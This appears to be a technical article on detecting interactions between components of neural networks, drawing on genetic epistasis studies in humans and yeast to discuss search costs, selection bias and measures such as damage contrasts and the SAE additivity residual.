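Geneticists have run even larger searches on observational data. Murk and DeWan (2016), in *Exhaustive Genome-Wide Search for SNP-SNP Interactions Across 10 Human Diseases*, used data from 45,171 people to test about 45 billion pairs of common variants for each of ten diseases. For each disease, they set aside about 1,000 people who had it and 3,000 who didn't, and used them only to check the findings.

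Only one pair passed the threshold of 1 in a trillion. It was for dermatophytosis, a fungal skin infection, and the interaction had the opposite sign in the held-out group. Across ten diseases, chance alone would produce an average of 0.45 such pairs for each of the two search methods, so a single false finding isn't surprising.

For most of the diseases, the search had at least 80% power to detect an interaction odds ratio of 1.5, which means that two variants together make the odds of disease 1.5 times what their separate effects predict. It had little power at 1.25. The result is therefore good evidence against strong interactions between common variants in those diseases, but not against weak ones.

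Other searches had similar trouble. *Properties of Local Interactions and Their Potential Value in Complementing Genome-Wide Association Studies* reports six strong pairs in one group of people and none in another. *Hypothesis-Based Analysis of Gene-Gene Interactions and Risk of Myocardial Infarction* retested the 45 to 50 best pairs from each of four analyses in an independent sample, and none remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

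Some scans have reported interactions. *Interactions within the MHC contribute to the genetic architecture of celiac disease* describes interactions within a dense cluster of immune genes, after scans of up to 133 billion pairs. An exhaustive scan for psoriasis also found evidence in this region. But nearby variants there are strongly correlated, which makes phantom interactions hard to rule out. Murk and DeWan therefore excluded all pairs within a million DNA letters of each other, which risks missing real interactions between neighbours.

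### Yeast double mutants

Experiments on yeast have found far more interactions. For *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function* (2016), Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues built more than 23 million double mutants and measured how well each one grew. The mutants covered about 90% of yeast's roughly 6,000 genes. The researchers deleted genes that yeast can live without and partly disabled the essential ones. They calculated each double mutant's expected fitness by multiplying the fitness values of the two single mutants.

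About 550,000 pairs grew worse than expected and 350,000 grew better, together about 4% of the pairs tested. A 5% significance level alone could have let through more than a million false positives, so the usual threshold also required fitness to differ from the expected value by more than 0.08.

Several features of the design explain why the yeast screens succeeded where the human scans struggled:

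- **Combinations.** The experimenters made every double mutant they needed. In the human data, when two independent variants each have a frequency of 0.15, the lowest that Murk and DeWan allowed, only about 23 of the 45,171 people would carry two copies of both.
- **Size of the change.** Deleting a gene usually has a much larger effect than a common human variant.
- **Background.** The yeast strains were otherwise nearly identical, so few hidden causes could accompany a particular combination.
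- **Precision.** Costanzo and colleagues grew four colonies of each double mutant. For one set of strains, they estimated the fitness of single mutants from an average of 350 control screens.

The comparison is inexact, because interactions between deleted genes don't show that the milder variants found in people interact strongly. But a double-knockout search in a language model shares most of the yeast screen's advantages.

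Searching for interactions among pairs of features can share a weakness with genetic screens. *TheCellMap.org* (Usaj, Tan and colleagues, 2017) describes how deleting one gene can damage its neighbour, so that some of the neighbour's interactions appear to belong to the deleted gene. It identifies 392 genes, under 7% of those tested, whose results this might have distorted. The same could happen with two SAE features whose directions overlap, because removing one also removes part of the other. Repeating the measurement wouldn't reveal the error, because it would recur each time.

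### The cost of a search

An exhaustive double-knockout search on one prompt takes one intact run, 16,384 single removals and 134 million joint removals. The table compares this with several narrower searches, counting forward passes, each of which is one run of the model on one input:

| Search | Forward passes per prompt |
|---|---|
| Every pair | 134,225,921 |
| Pairs with at least one of the 500 features with the strongest separate effects | 8,083,135 |
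| Each feature against 20 random backgrounds | 327,700 |
| Pairs among the 500 features with the strongest separate effects | 141,135 |
| Pairs of groups, with 128 groups of 128 features | 8,257 |

On 100 prompts, the exhaustive search takes 13.4 billion passes, while testing only pairs among the 500 strongest features takes 14.1 million.

An experimenter can run far fewer passes by skipping inactive features, since setting a feature to zero does nothing if it is already zero. If only 100 features are active on a prompt, 5,051 passes cover every pair among them. But this doesn't test pairs that aren't active together, so rare combinations still require specially written prompts.

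### Ways to narrow the search

The simplest filter removes each feature alone and keeps those whose removal does the most damage. It assumes that interacting features also matter separately. This assumption has some support in yeast, where genes whose loss did more harm tended to have more interactions. Murk and DeWan found a similar pattern in heart disease. When both genetic variants in a pair showed some separate effect, 20% of the pairs selected for follow-up passed a lenient check in people set aside for testing. When neither did, 2.5% passed, the rate expected by chance. But the people set aside came from the same study as those used to select the pairs, so a shared hidden cause could have produced part of the difference.

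The filter didn't solve their problem. It left 16,284 variants, which form about as many pairs as the SAE features do, and the strongest pair that passed the lenient check was still far from the corrected threshold. In a narrower search, *Filter-free exhaustive odds ratio-based genome-wide interaction approach pinpoints evidence for interaction in the HLA region in psoriasis* tested the 153 pairs among 18 variants with known separate effects. The smallest p-value was 0.003, which also missed the threshold of about 0.0003 for 153 tests.

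Filtering can also discard the interactions researchers most want to find, such as backups. It would have missed the DNABERT-2 pair, whose rows do little damage separately. In *Two-Stage Two-Locus Models in Genome-Wide Association*, Evans, Marchini and colleagues (2006) simulated many kinds of interaction and found that filtering usually had less power than testing every pair, even though it needed a lighter correction for multiple tests. Requiring only one member of a pair to pass the filter lost fewer interactions, but for some unusual interactions this version still lost power, even with a filter as lenient as p < 0.5.

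BOOST, a program that Niel and colleagues describe, avoids this weakness. It applies a fast approximation of the interaction test to every pair, then runs the full test on those that pass. It can therefore find pairs whose members have no separate effects, but it still has to examine every pair.

A variant shows marginal epistasis if its effect depends on the rest of the genome, and a test for this doesn't need to identify the other variants involved. *Detecting epistasis with the marginal epistasis test in genetic mapping studies of quantitative traits* introduced one such test, MAPIT. The version used by Fu and colleagues models the target variant's interactions with all other variants as random draws from a distribution centred on zero, then tests whether the distribution's variance exceeds zero. Positive and negative interactions therefore don't cancel. Testing each SAE feature this way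 takes 16,384 tests instead of 134 million for all pairs, which relaxes the Bonferroni threshold to about 3 in a million.

The test works best when a feature has many weak interactions, so it may miss a single strong one. Finding the partners afterwards can also be hard. Fu and colleagues confirmed all five signals they could check in a separate American database. But when they tested the partners of their 16 signals one at a time, only four signals had significant partners on the same chromosome, and only one had a partner on a different chromosome.

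In a language model, an experimenter can remove a random set of other features, measure the target feature's effect, and do this for 20 different sets. If the effect changes, the target interacts with something in those sets. If each set contains 10% of the features, there is a 12% chance that a particular partner is in none of the 20 sets.

**Weights.** Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, proposed Neural Interaction Detection, which ranks interactions without running the network on any inputs. Two inputs can interact only if they reach a common neuron, so the method scores them at each neuron in the first hidden layer:

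score = (neuron's influence on the output) × (average size of the two input weights)

The average must be zero if either weight is zero, as the geometric mean is. The influence is an upper bound, calculated by multiplying the absolute values of the later weights along each path to the output and adding up the products.

This method assumes that large weights create strong interactions and that the first hidden layer is a good enough guide to the whole network. It can miss interactions that arise only in later layers, and it can produce false positives because a ReLU neuron whose total stays positive only adds its inputs. Tsang and colleagues also trained their networks with a penalty that removed unimportant connections, whereas ordinary language models are trained without one.

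**Random joint ablations** remove a random set of many features in each run, so each run can provide information about many pairs. A regression then fits the output with a term for each feature and each pair, and a lasso penalty sets most of the coefficients to zero. This assumes that few pairs interact and that interactions among three or more features are small. It tends to miss weak interactions, since the penalty also removes small coefficients. The regression here would need 134 million pair terms, and Thies and colleagues, who use similar regressions as proxies for Shapley indices, warn that the number of terms makes them impractical when there are many features.

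A higher removal rate removes each pair of features together more often, but removing too many features may break the model. If each feature independently has a 10% chance of removal, 10,000 runs will remove a given pair together about 100 times. At 1%, they will do so about once.

An experimenter can remove whole groups of related features, then search for interacting feature pairs only between groups that interact. This assumes that the interactions between two groups mostly have the same sign, since opposite signs can cancel. It also misses interactions inside a group unless the experimenter tests those separately.

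Yeast genes show this kind of organisation. Costanzo and colleagues found negative interactions between 63% of gene pairs that belonged to the same essential protein complex, a group of proteins that work together. They also found pairs of complexes linked mostly by interactions of one sign, although they estimated that up to 35% of their group-level findings could be false. Knowledge of function was less useful in Murk and DeWan's human scans, where none of the few selected pairs whose genes were already known to interact passed even the lenient check.

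### Selecting and confirming on separate data

A pair can have the largest measured contrast because its interaction is strong, because sampling error inflated the measurement, or both. The largest contrasts found in a search therefore overstate their true values on average, a bias known as the winner's curse.

Suppose each contrast has a standard error of 0.1 logits. Even if no pair interacts, the largest of 134 million measured contrasts will be about 0.58. Real interactions that pass a significance threshold also tend to look stronger than they are. If a pair has a true contrast of 0.47, its estimate must exceed about 0.63 to pass the Bonferroni threshold. Estimates that pass have a mean of 0.67, which is about 40% too high.

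Murk and DeWan's results show the same bias. The strongest pair for heart disease had an odds ratio of 1.22 in the search data and 1.01 in the held-out data. For depression, the odds ratios were 0.79 and 1.00. If we invert both odds ratios for each pair that was below 1 in the search data, the geometric mean for the top pairs across all ten diseases falls from 1.25 in the search data to 1.02 in the held-out data.

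They also list the strongest pair for each disease that passed the lenient check. The odds ratios for these pairs are about as large in the second sample as in the first, but this is weak evidence that the interactions are real, because the pairs had to do well in both samples to be listed. A fair report includes every pair the researcher tried to confirm.

For a language model, the researcher should split the prompts before the search and keep near-copies, such as prompts from the same template, on the same side of the split. The output scale, background and replacement values should stay fixed after selection. Confirming 100 selected pairs on 1,000 new prompts takes at most 301,000 forward passes, because each prompt needs one intact run, up to 200 single removals and 100 joint removals. The Bonferroni threshold is then 0.0005 instead of 4 in 10 billion.

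The reported contrasts should come only from the new prompts, since pooling them with the search data would bring back part of the bias. If the search used recorded activations, the features should also be set directly in the confirmation test, because a phantom interaction can reappear in any new sample from the same source.

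## Measuring and reporting interaction strength

After finding an interaction, a researcher has to describe how strong it is. The common measures answer different questions, so they can rank the same pairs differently. In the table, D_A, D_B and D_AB are the damages from removing A, B and both:

| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Damage contrast | D_AB − D_A − D_B | How many logits does a sum of single damages miss? |
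| Damage ratio | D_AB ÷ (D_A + D_B) | How large is the joint damage relative to that sum? |
| Share of variance | interaction variance ÷ total variance | How much of the output's variation can no sum of single effects explain? |
| Held-out gain | error of an additive model − error with a pair term added | Does the interaction help to predict new interventions? |
| Spread and sign | standard deviation of the contrast, and share of positive values | Does the interaction change between backgrounds? |
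| Co-occurrence-weighted contrast | frequency of A and B together × contrast | How far does the interaction shift the average output on these inputs? |

### Contrasts and ratios

Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, measured damage contrasts between groups of heads in GPT-2 small on the names task. On one prompt template, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.463, removing the eight supposed backups lowered it by 0.350, and removing both groups lowered it by 1.869. The contrast, which is the joint drop minus the sum of the separate drops, is about 1.06. If the intact model favoured the right name by 1.5 logits, adding the separate drops would predict a remaining lead of 0.69, but removing both groups would make the model favour the wrong name by 0.37. If the intact model's lead were 5 logits, it would still favour the right name after both groups were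 removed. A contrast is therefore hard to interpret without the outputs of the intact model, the model with each group removed, and the model with both removed.

The damage ratio is about 2.3 here, which is easy to interpret because both single damages are well above zero. It is much less useful for the two DNABERT-2 rows, whose single damages were 0.0218 and 0.0064 and whose joint damage was 2.0400, giving a ratio of 72. If each single damage were wrong by up to 0.01 in the same direction, the ratio could be anywhere from 42 to 249, while the contrast would stay between 1.99 and 2.03.

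Ratios also mislead when removing a component helps. With mean replacement, averaged over eight prompt conditions, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.304, removing the two negative name movers raised it by 2.270, and removing both groups raised it by 0.136. Counting drops as positive, the contrast is −0.136 − 0.304 + 2.270 = +1.83, but the ratio of the joint drop to the sum of the separate drops is −0.136 ÷ −1.966 = 0.07. This ratio is far below 1 and the ratio for the backups is far above 1, although both contrasts are positive.

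For the Geneformer triplets, Kendiukhov divided the absolute joint effect by the sum of the absolute single effects. This prevents the single effects from cancelling in the denominator, but it can make additive effects of opposite sign look redundant. For example, perfectly additive effects of +3 and −1 have a joint effect of 2 and a ratio of 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5.

A ratio can still be good for finding candidates. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and ranked heads by how much their effect grew. Dividing the new effect by the old one scored 0.984 at picking out the eight supposed backups, and subtracting the old effect scored 0.941, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.064). They kept subtraction as their default, partly because division is unstable when the original effect is close to zero.

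### Predictions and backgrounds

Erramilli also tested whether each interaction helps predict the effects of new interventions, by removing 239 combinations of heads from the three groups. A baseline model used the number of heads missing from each group to predict the damage, and extended models also used the product of the fractions missing from two groups. Erramilli tested each model on combinations it had not been fitted to.

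| Groups | Damage contrast | Contrast per pair of heads | Fall in average held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers and backups | 1.08 | 0.045 | 0.008 |
| Name movers and negative name movers | 1.83 | 0.305 | 0.127 |
| Backups and negative name movers | 0.50 | 0.031 | 0.000 |

The baseline's average error was 0.386 logits. The contrast in the first row is 59% of the contrast in the second, but the gain is only 7% as large. In the third row, a contrast of half a logit gives no detectable gain.

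A small gain therefore doesn't show that an interaction is weak. The contrasts come from removing whole groups, but most of the test combinations removed only parts of them. If the backups matter mainly once nearly all the name movers are gone, few of the combinations would reveal the interaction, and a product of fractions would fit it poorly. The gain also depends on which combinations the experimenter tests.

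Held-out gain is better suited to deciding whether a predictive model needs interactions. Erramilli recommends adding pair terms only if the additive model's held-out error exceeds the noise floor and the pair terms reduce that error reproducibly. In an experiment on refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B, an additive model with a simple correction explained 98.3% of the held-out variance, and pair terms brought no detectable improvement.

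The spread and sign of the contrast can show reversals that are lost in an average, as in the rule ab − 2abc, but they can also show false ones. If the true contrast is +0.5 in every background, but each measured value averages only a few prompts and has a standard error of 0.5, about 16% of the measured values will be negative. The spread is evidence of real variation only if it is larger than the standard errors alone would produce.

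### The additivity residual

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) developed a share-of-variance measure for interventions on SAE features. For each prompt, they take the K most active features at one layer and token position, keep a random subset, and subtract the contributions of the others from the activation. The rest of the activation, including the SAE's reconstruction error, stays the same. They then run the rest of the model and record an output such as the logit difference.

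Their SAE additivity residual, SAR, is the share of the output's variance across subsets that the best-fitting simple model leaves unexplained:

SAR_r = (mean squared error of the best model with terms for up to r features) ÷ (variance of the output)

SAR_1 is the residual after fitting a sum of single-feature effects, and SAR_2 is the residual after adding a term for every pair of features. Both are zero if single-feature effects fully explain the output.

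If each feature stays with probability p, independently of the others, each pair's contribution follows from the earlier variance split for two features. In one fixed background, that split writes the output as a constant, two single-feature terms and I·ab, where a = A − p, b = B − p, and A and B are 1 if the feature stays and 0 if it doesn't. With more features, I can differ between backgrounds. Its mean becomes the coefficient of ab, and its variation around that mean goes into terms for larger groups, which are uncorrelated with ab. Since ab has variance [p(1 − p)]², the pair's contribution to the output's variance is

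[p(1 − p)]² × (mean I)²

The factor is 0.0625 at p = 0.5 and 0.0081 at p = 0.9, so the same mean contrast adds about eight times as much variance at p = 0.5. The pair's share of the variance changes less, because a single feature contributes p(1 − p) times the square of its average effect, and p(1 − p) also falls, from 0.25 to 0.09. Relative to single effects of a fixed size, the pair contributes 2.8 times as much variance at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.9, so residuals measured at different values of p aren't comparable.

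For a group of k features, the factor is [p(1 − p)]^k, so at p = 0.5 a three-way contrast has a quarter of the weight of a pair contrast of the same size.

SAR_1 includes interactions of every size, so it can detect a reversal that cancels in a pair's average. For ab − 2abc at p = 0.5, the pair a and b contributes nothing, but the other two pairs and the three-way term bring SAR_1 to 75%. However, SAR_1 can't show which features interact.

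### Residuals in language models

Ma and colleagues estimated SAR_1 in 57 settings, each a combination of model, layer and behaviour. Their main experiments used one layer each of Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. The six behaviours were copying a name, subject–verb agreement, choosing a pronoun, recalling a fact, the names task and comparing numbers. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features and sampled 384 subsets of them with p = 0.5, using 256 to fit the models and 128 to test them.

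The median residual was positive in all 57 settings. In the 18 main settings, it ranged from 1.5% for the names task in Mistral to 8.2% for pronouns in Llama. Control outputs that were exactly linear in the activation gave residuals of about 10⁻¹³, so rounding can't explain these values. Fitting with only 256 subsets inflates the residuals somewhat, because the test error includes errors in the fitted coefficients.

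The residuals depend on which directions count as features. Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 learned contributions with random mixtures of them that had the same sum and spanned the same space. The learned features had a lower median residual than the mixtures in all 18 settings. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral, the median was 2.2% for the learned features and 12.0% for the mixtures. The difference was much smaller for number comparison in the same model, at 6.5% and 6.6%.

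This control is well matched because, at p = 0.5, the mixtures leave both the average edited activation and its covariance unchanged, so the typical edit is no larger. But the result doesn't show that SAE features are the units the model computes with. An additive model exactly fits any function of one on/off feature, so residuals will be low if a few learned features carry most of the effect. Suppose the output is the square of a single contribution of size 1. Removing that contribution changes the output from 1 to 0, which an additive model fits exactly. If two features each carry half of the contribution, the four outputs are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 1, and I = +0.5. Mixing features could create interactions in the same way.

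Pair terms improved predictions even where the residuals were small. Ma and colleagues measured rank fidelity, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs of the test subsets. Adding pair terms raised the average rank fidelity from 0.978 to 0.996 and improved it in all 18 settings. Replacing the 120 pair terms with 120 random three-way terms gave worse predictions in every setting, so extra flexibility doesn't explain the gain.

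The rankings are also more reproducible than the residuals. When Ma and colleagues drew new subsets for the same prompts, the estimate of SAR_1 typically varied by about 14% of its value, while the rank fidelity of the additive model varied by 0.4%.

Interactions mattered more in a steering experiment, where the researchers added SAE directions to the activations instead of removing features. They tested 1,024 combinations of 16 published directions at different layers of Llama-3.1 8B, using 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. Adding pair terms raised rank fidelity from 0.587 to 0.779 and lowered the residual from 64% to 39%.

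The steering residual isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones. It was measured on accuracy, where additive changes in logits can appear as interactions when a question's answer flips. The edits also affected many layers, so edits to earlier layers could change the effects of edits to later ones. Rank fidelity improved in ten of the 14 subjects, including chemistry, where it rose from 0.317 to 0.713, but it fell from 0.506 to 0.416 in law. Each subject had only 100 questions, so some of the variation between subjects may come from a few answers.

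### What small residuals can hide

The residuals are mostly small, so a sum of single effects is a good approximation for these edits to these features. This is useful for choosing which features to keep or remove, but it is much weaker evidence about the mechanism.

Suppose 14 of the 16 features each add 1 to the logit difference, while the other two add 2 when both are present and nothing otherwise. At p = 0.5, each of those two also has an average effect of 1, so the single effects contribute 16 × 0.25 = 4 to the variance. The pair has a contrast of 2 and contributes 4/16 = 0.25. The residual is 0.25/4.25, or 5.9%, which is within the range that Ma and colleagues found, even though two features form a perfect AND. The residual would be the same if all 120 pairs had contrasts of about 0.18 instead.

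The model may also have combined the features before the layer where the experimenter edits them. Erramilli demonstrated this with a program that detects A followed by B, compiled into a transformer with Tracr. An additive model was sufficient when it included a feature for the completed detection. For the same computation, an additive model with only the features "the previous token is A" and "the current token is B" explained about half of the detector's variance, roughly what the formula for AND predicts when each feature occurs about a third of the time. Adding the product of the two features raised the share to 100%.

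Results from different layers of language models are consistent with this. From the earliest to the latest layer tested, SAR_1 fell in eight of nine comparisons, for example from 17.7% to 2.0% for name copying in Mistral. It also fell in eight of nine comparisons for the random mixtures, so part of the decrease probably comes from having less computation left after the edit. A low residual at a late layer therefore doesn't show that the model as a whole adds its features.

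SAR_1 also depends on the size of the edit and the number of features. Halving the removed contributions lowered SAR_1 in eight of nine settings, as expected if smaller changes make a smooth system look more additive. For number comparison in Gemma-3 1B, raising the number of features, K, from 6 to 20 increased SAR_1 from 4.6% to 8.7%. Each prompt's test covers only the features active on that prompt, so it can't detect interactions with inactive features.

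### Strength and importance

An interaction's strength in the mechanism is its contrast when an experimenter sets both features in a stated background. Its importance on a given distribution of inputs also depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose two features in a moderation filter have a contrast of 5 logits but occur together in one message in 100,000. Multiplying the contrast by that frequency gives 0.00005 logits. A pair with a contrast of only 0.01 logits that occurs together in 10% of messages scores 0.001 logits, 20 times as much.

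Existing measures differ in whether they reflect how often features are active. *PolySAE* (2026) describes an SAE whose decoder includes products of features, so that "coffee" and "star" together can represent Starbucks. It measures a pair's interaction strength by the size of its product term, which depends only on the trained parameters. *Interactions between crosscoder features* instead multiplies weights by the activations on each token, so its average also reflects how often and how strongly the features are active. Neither measure isolates interaction strength in the model's mechanism. The *PolySAE* measure describes how the SAE reconstructs activations, and its value may mean little for a pair that rarely occurred together in training.

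For some decisions, a company that runs the filter needs to consider only importance. If the messages will stay much the same and the company wants to improve average accuracy, it should start with the interactions that affect the most messages. A large contrast that appears only in activations the model never produces may not matter.

But frequencies can change while the model stays the same. If people start sending threats and the rare pair comes to appear in one message in 100, its importance increases a thousandfold, to 0.05. Only someone who recorded the contrast and the frequency separately, rather than just their product, can recalculate this. Mistakes on rare cases can also be the most harmful, and a threat filter is meant to catch rare messages.

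A defender of the objection could reply that importance should include these costs and be calculated over the distribution expected in future. That definition is better, but calculating importance this way still requires the contrast. The objection is therefore a good reason to report importance as well as strength.

Strength also depends partly on the input distribution, because the contrast can vary with the background. A researcher should average the contrast over backgrounds in which both features occur before multiplying it by a frequency, because the average over all inputs can have the opposite sign.

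### A reporting checklist

The table lists what a report of an interaction should contain. The example is the interaction between the name movers (A) and their supposed backups (B) in GPT-2 small. The example combines results from Gong and colleagues with a separate measurement by Erramilli on the same heads.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Output scale | Logit difference between the two names |
| Replacement value | Zero |
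| Background distribution | Rest of the model intact; four sets of prompts from one template of the names task |
| Four outputs | Y11 = 2.57, Y10 = 2.27, Y01 = 2.29, Y00 = 1.27 |
| Contrast | Damage contrast: 1.30 − 0.30 − 0.28 = +0.72; I = −0.72 |
| Interval | Erramilli, zero replacement, eight prompt conditions: +1.27, 95% interval 1.01 to 1.56 |
| Second replacement value | Erramilli, mean replacement: +1.08 |
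| Noise floor | Random set of heads of the same size: joint damage about equal to the sum of single damages |
| Partial strength | Average damage from removing one backup head: 0.047 with the name movers intact, 0.076 with them at half strength, 0.104 with them removed |
| Frequency | Every prompt contains the task, so these results don't measure importance in ordinary text |

A ratio should be reported with the units used to calculate it. Gong and colleagues report a ratio of 1.9 for these heads, based on removing the 11 heads one at a time. Dividing by the damages from removing the two groups instead gives 2.2.

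The noise floor is the contrast between unrelated components under the same procedure. Ideally, a report would give the random groups' contrasts in logits so that readers could compare them directly with the 0.72.

The results at partial strength help to rule out a sudden breakdown. With the name movers at half strength, the damage from removing a backup head rises by 0.029 on average, about half of the 0.057 rise when the name movers are fully removed. A smooth interaction would produce this pattern when the experimenter weakens only one side. The damage from removing random heads falls slightly instead.

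The contrast of 0.72 lies well outside Erramilli's interval, although both studies replaced the same heads' outputs with zero. The interval reflects variation across four sentence frames and 128 pairs of names, but not the other differences between the two sets of prompts, which probably account for much of the gap. Both studies found a positive contrast, but each estimate of its size applies only to the prompts used in that study.
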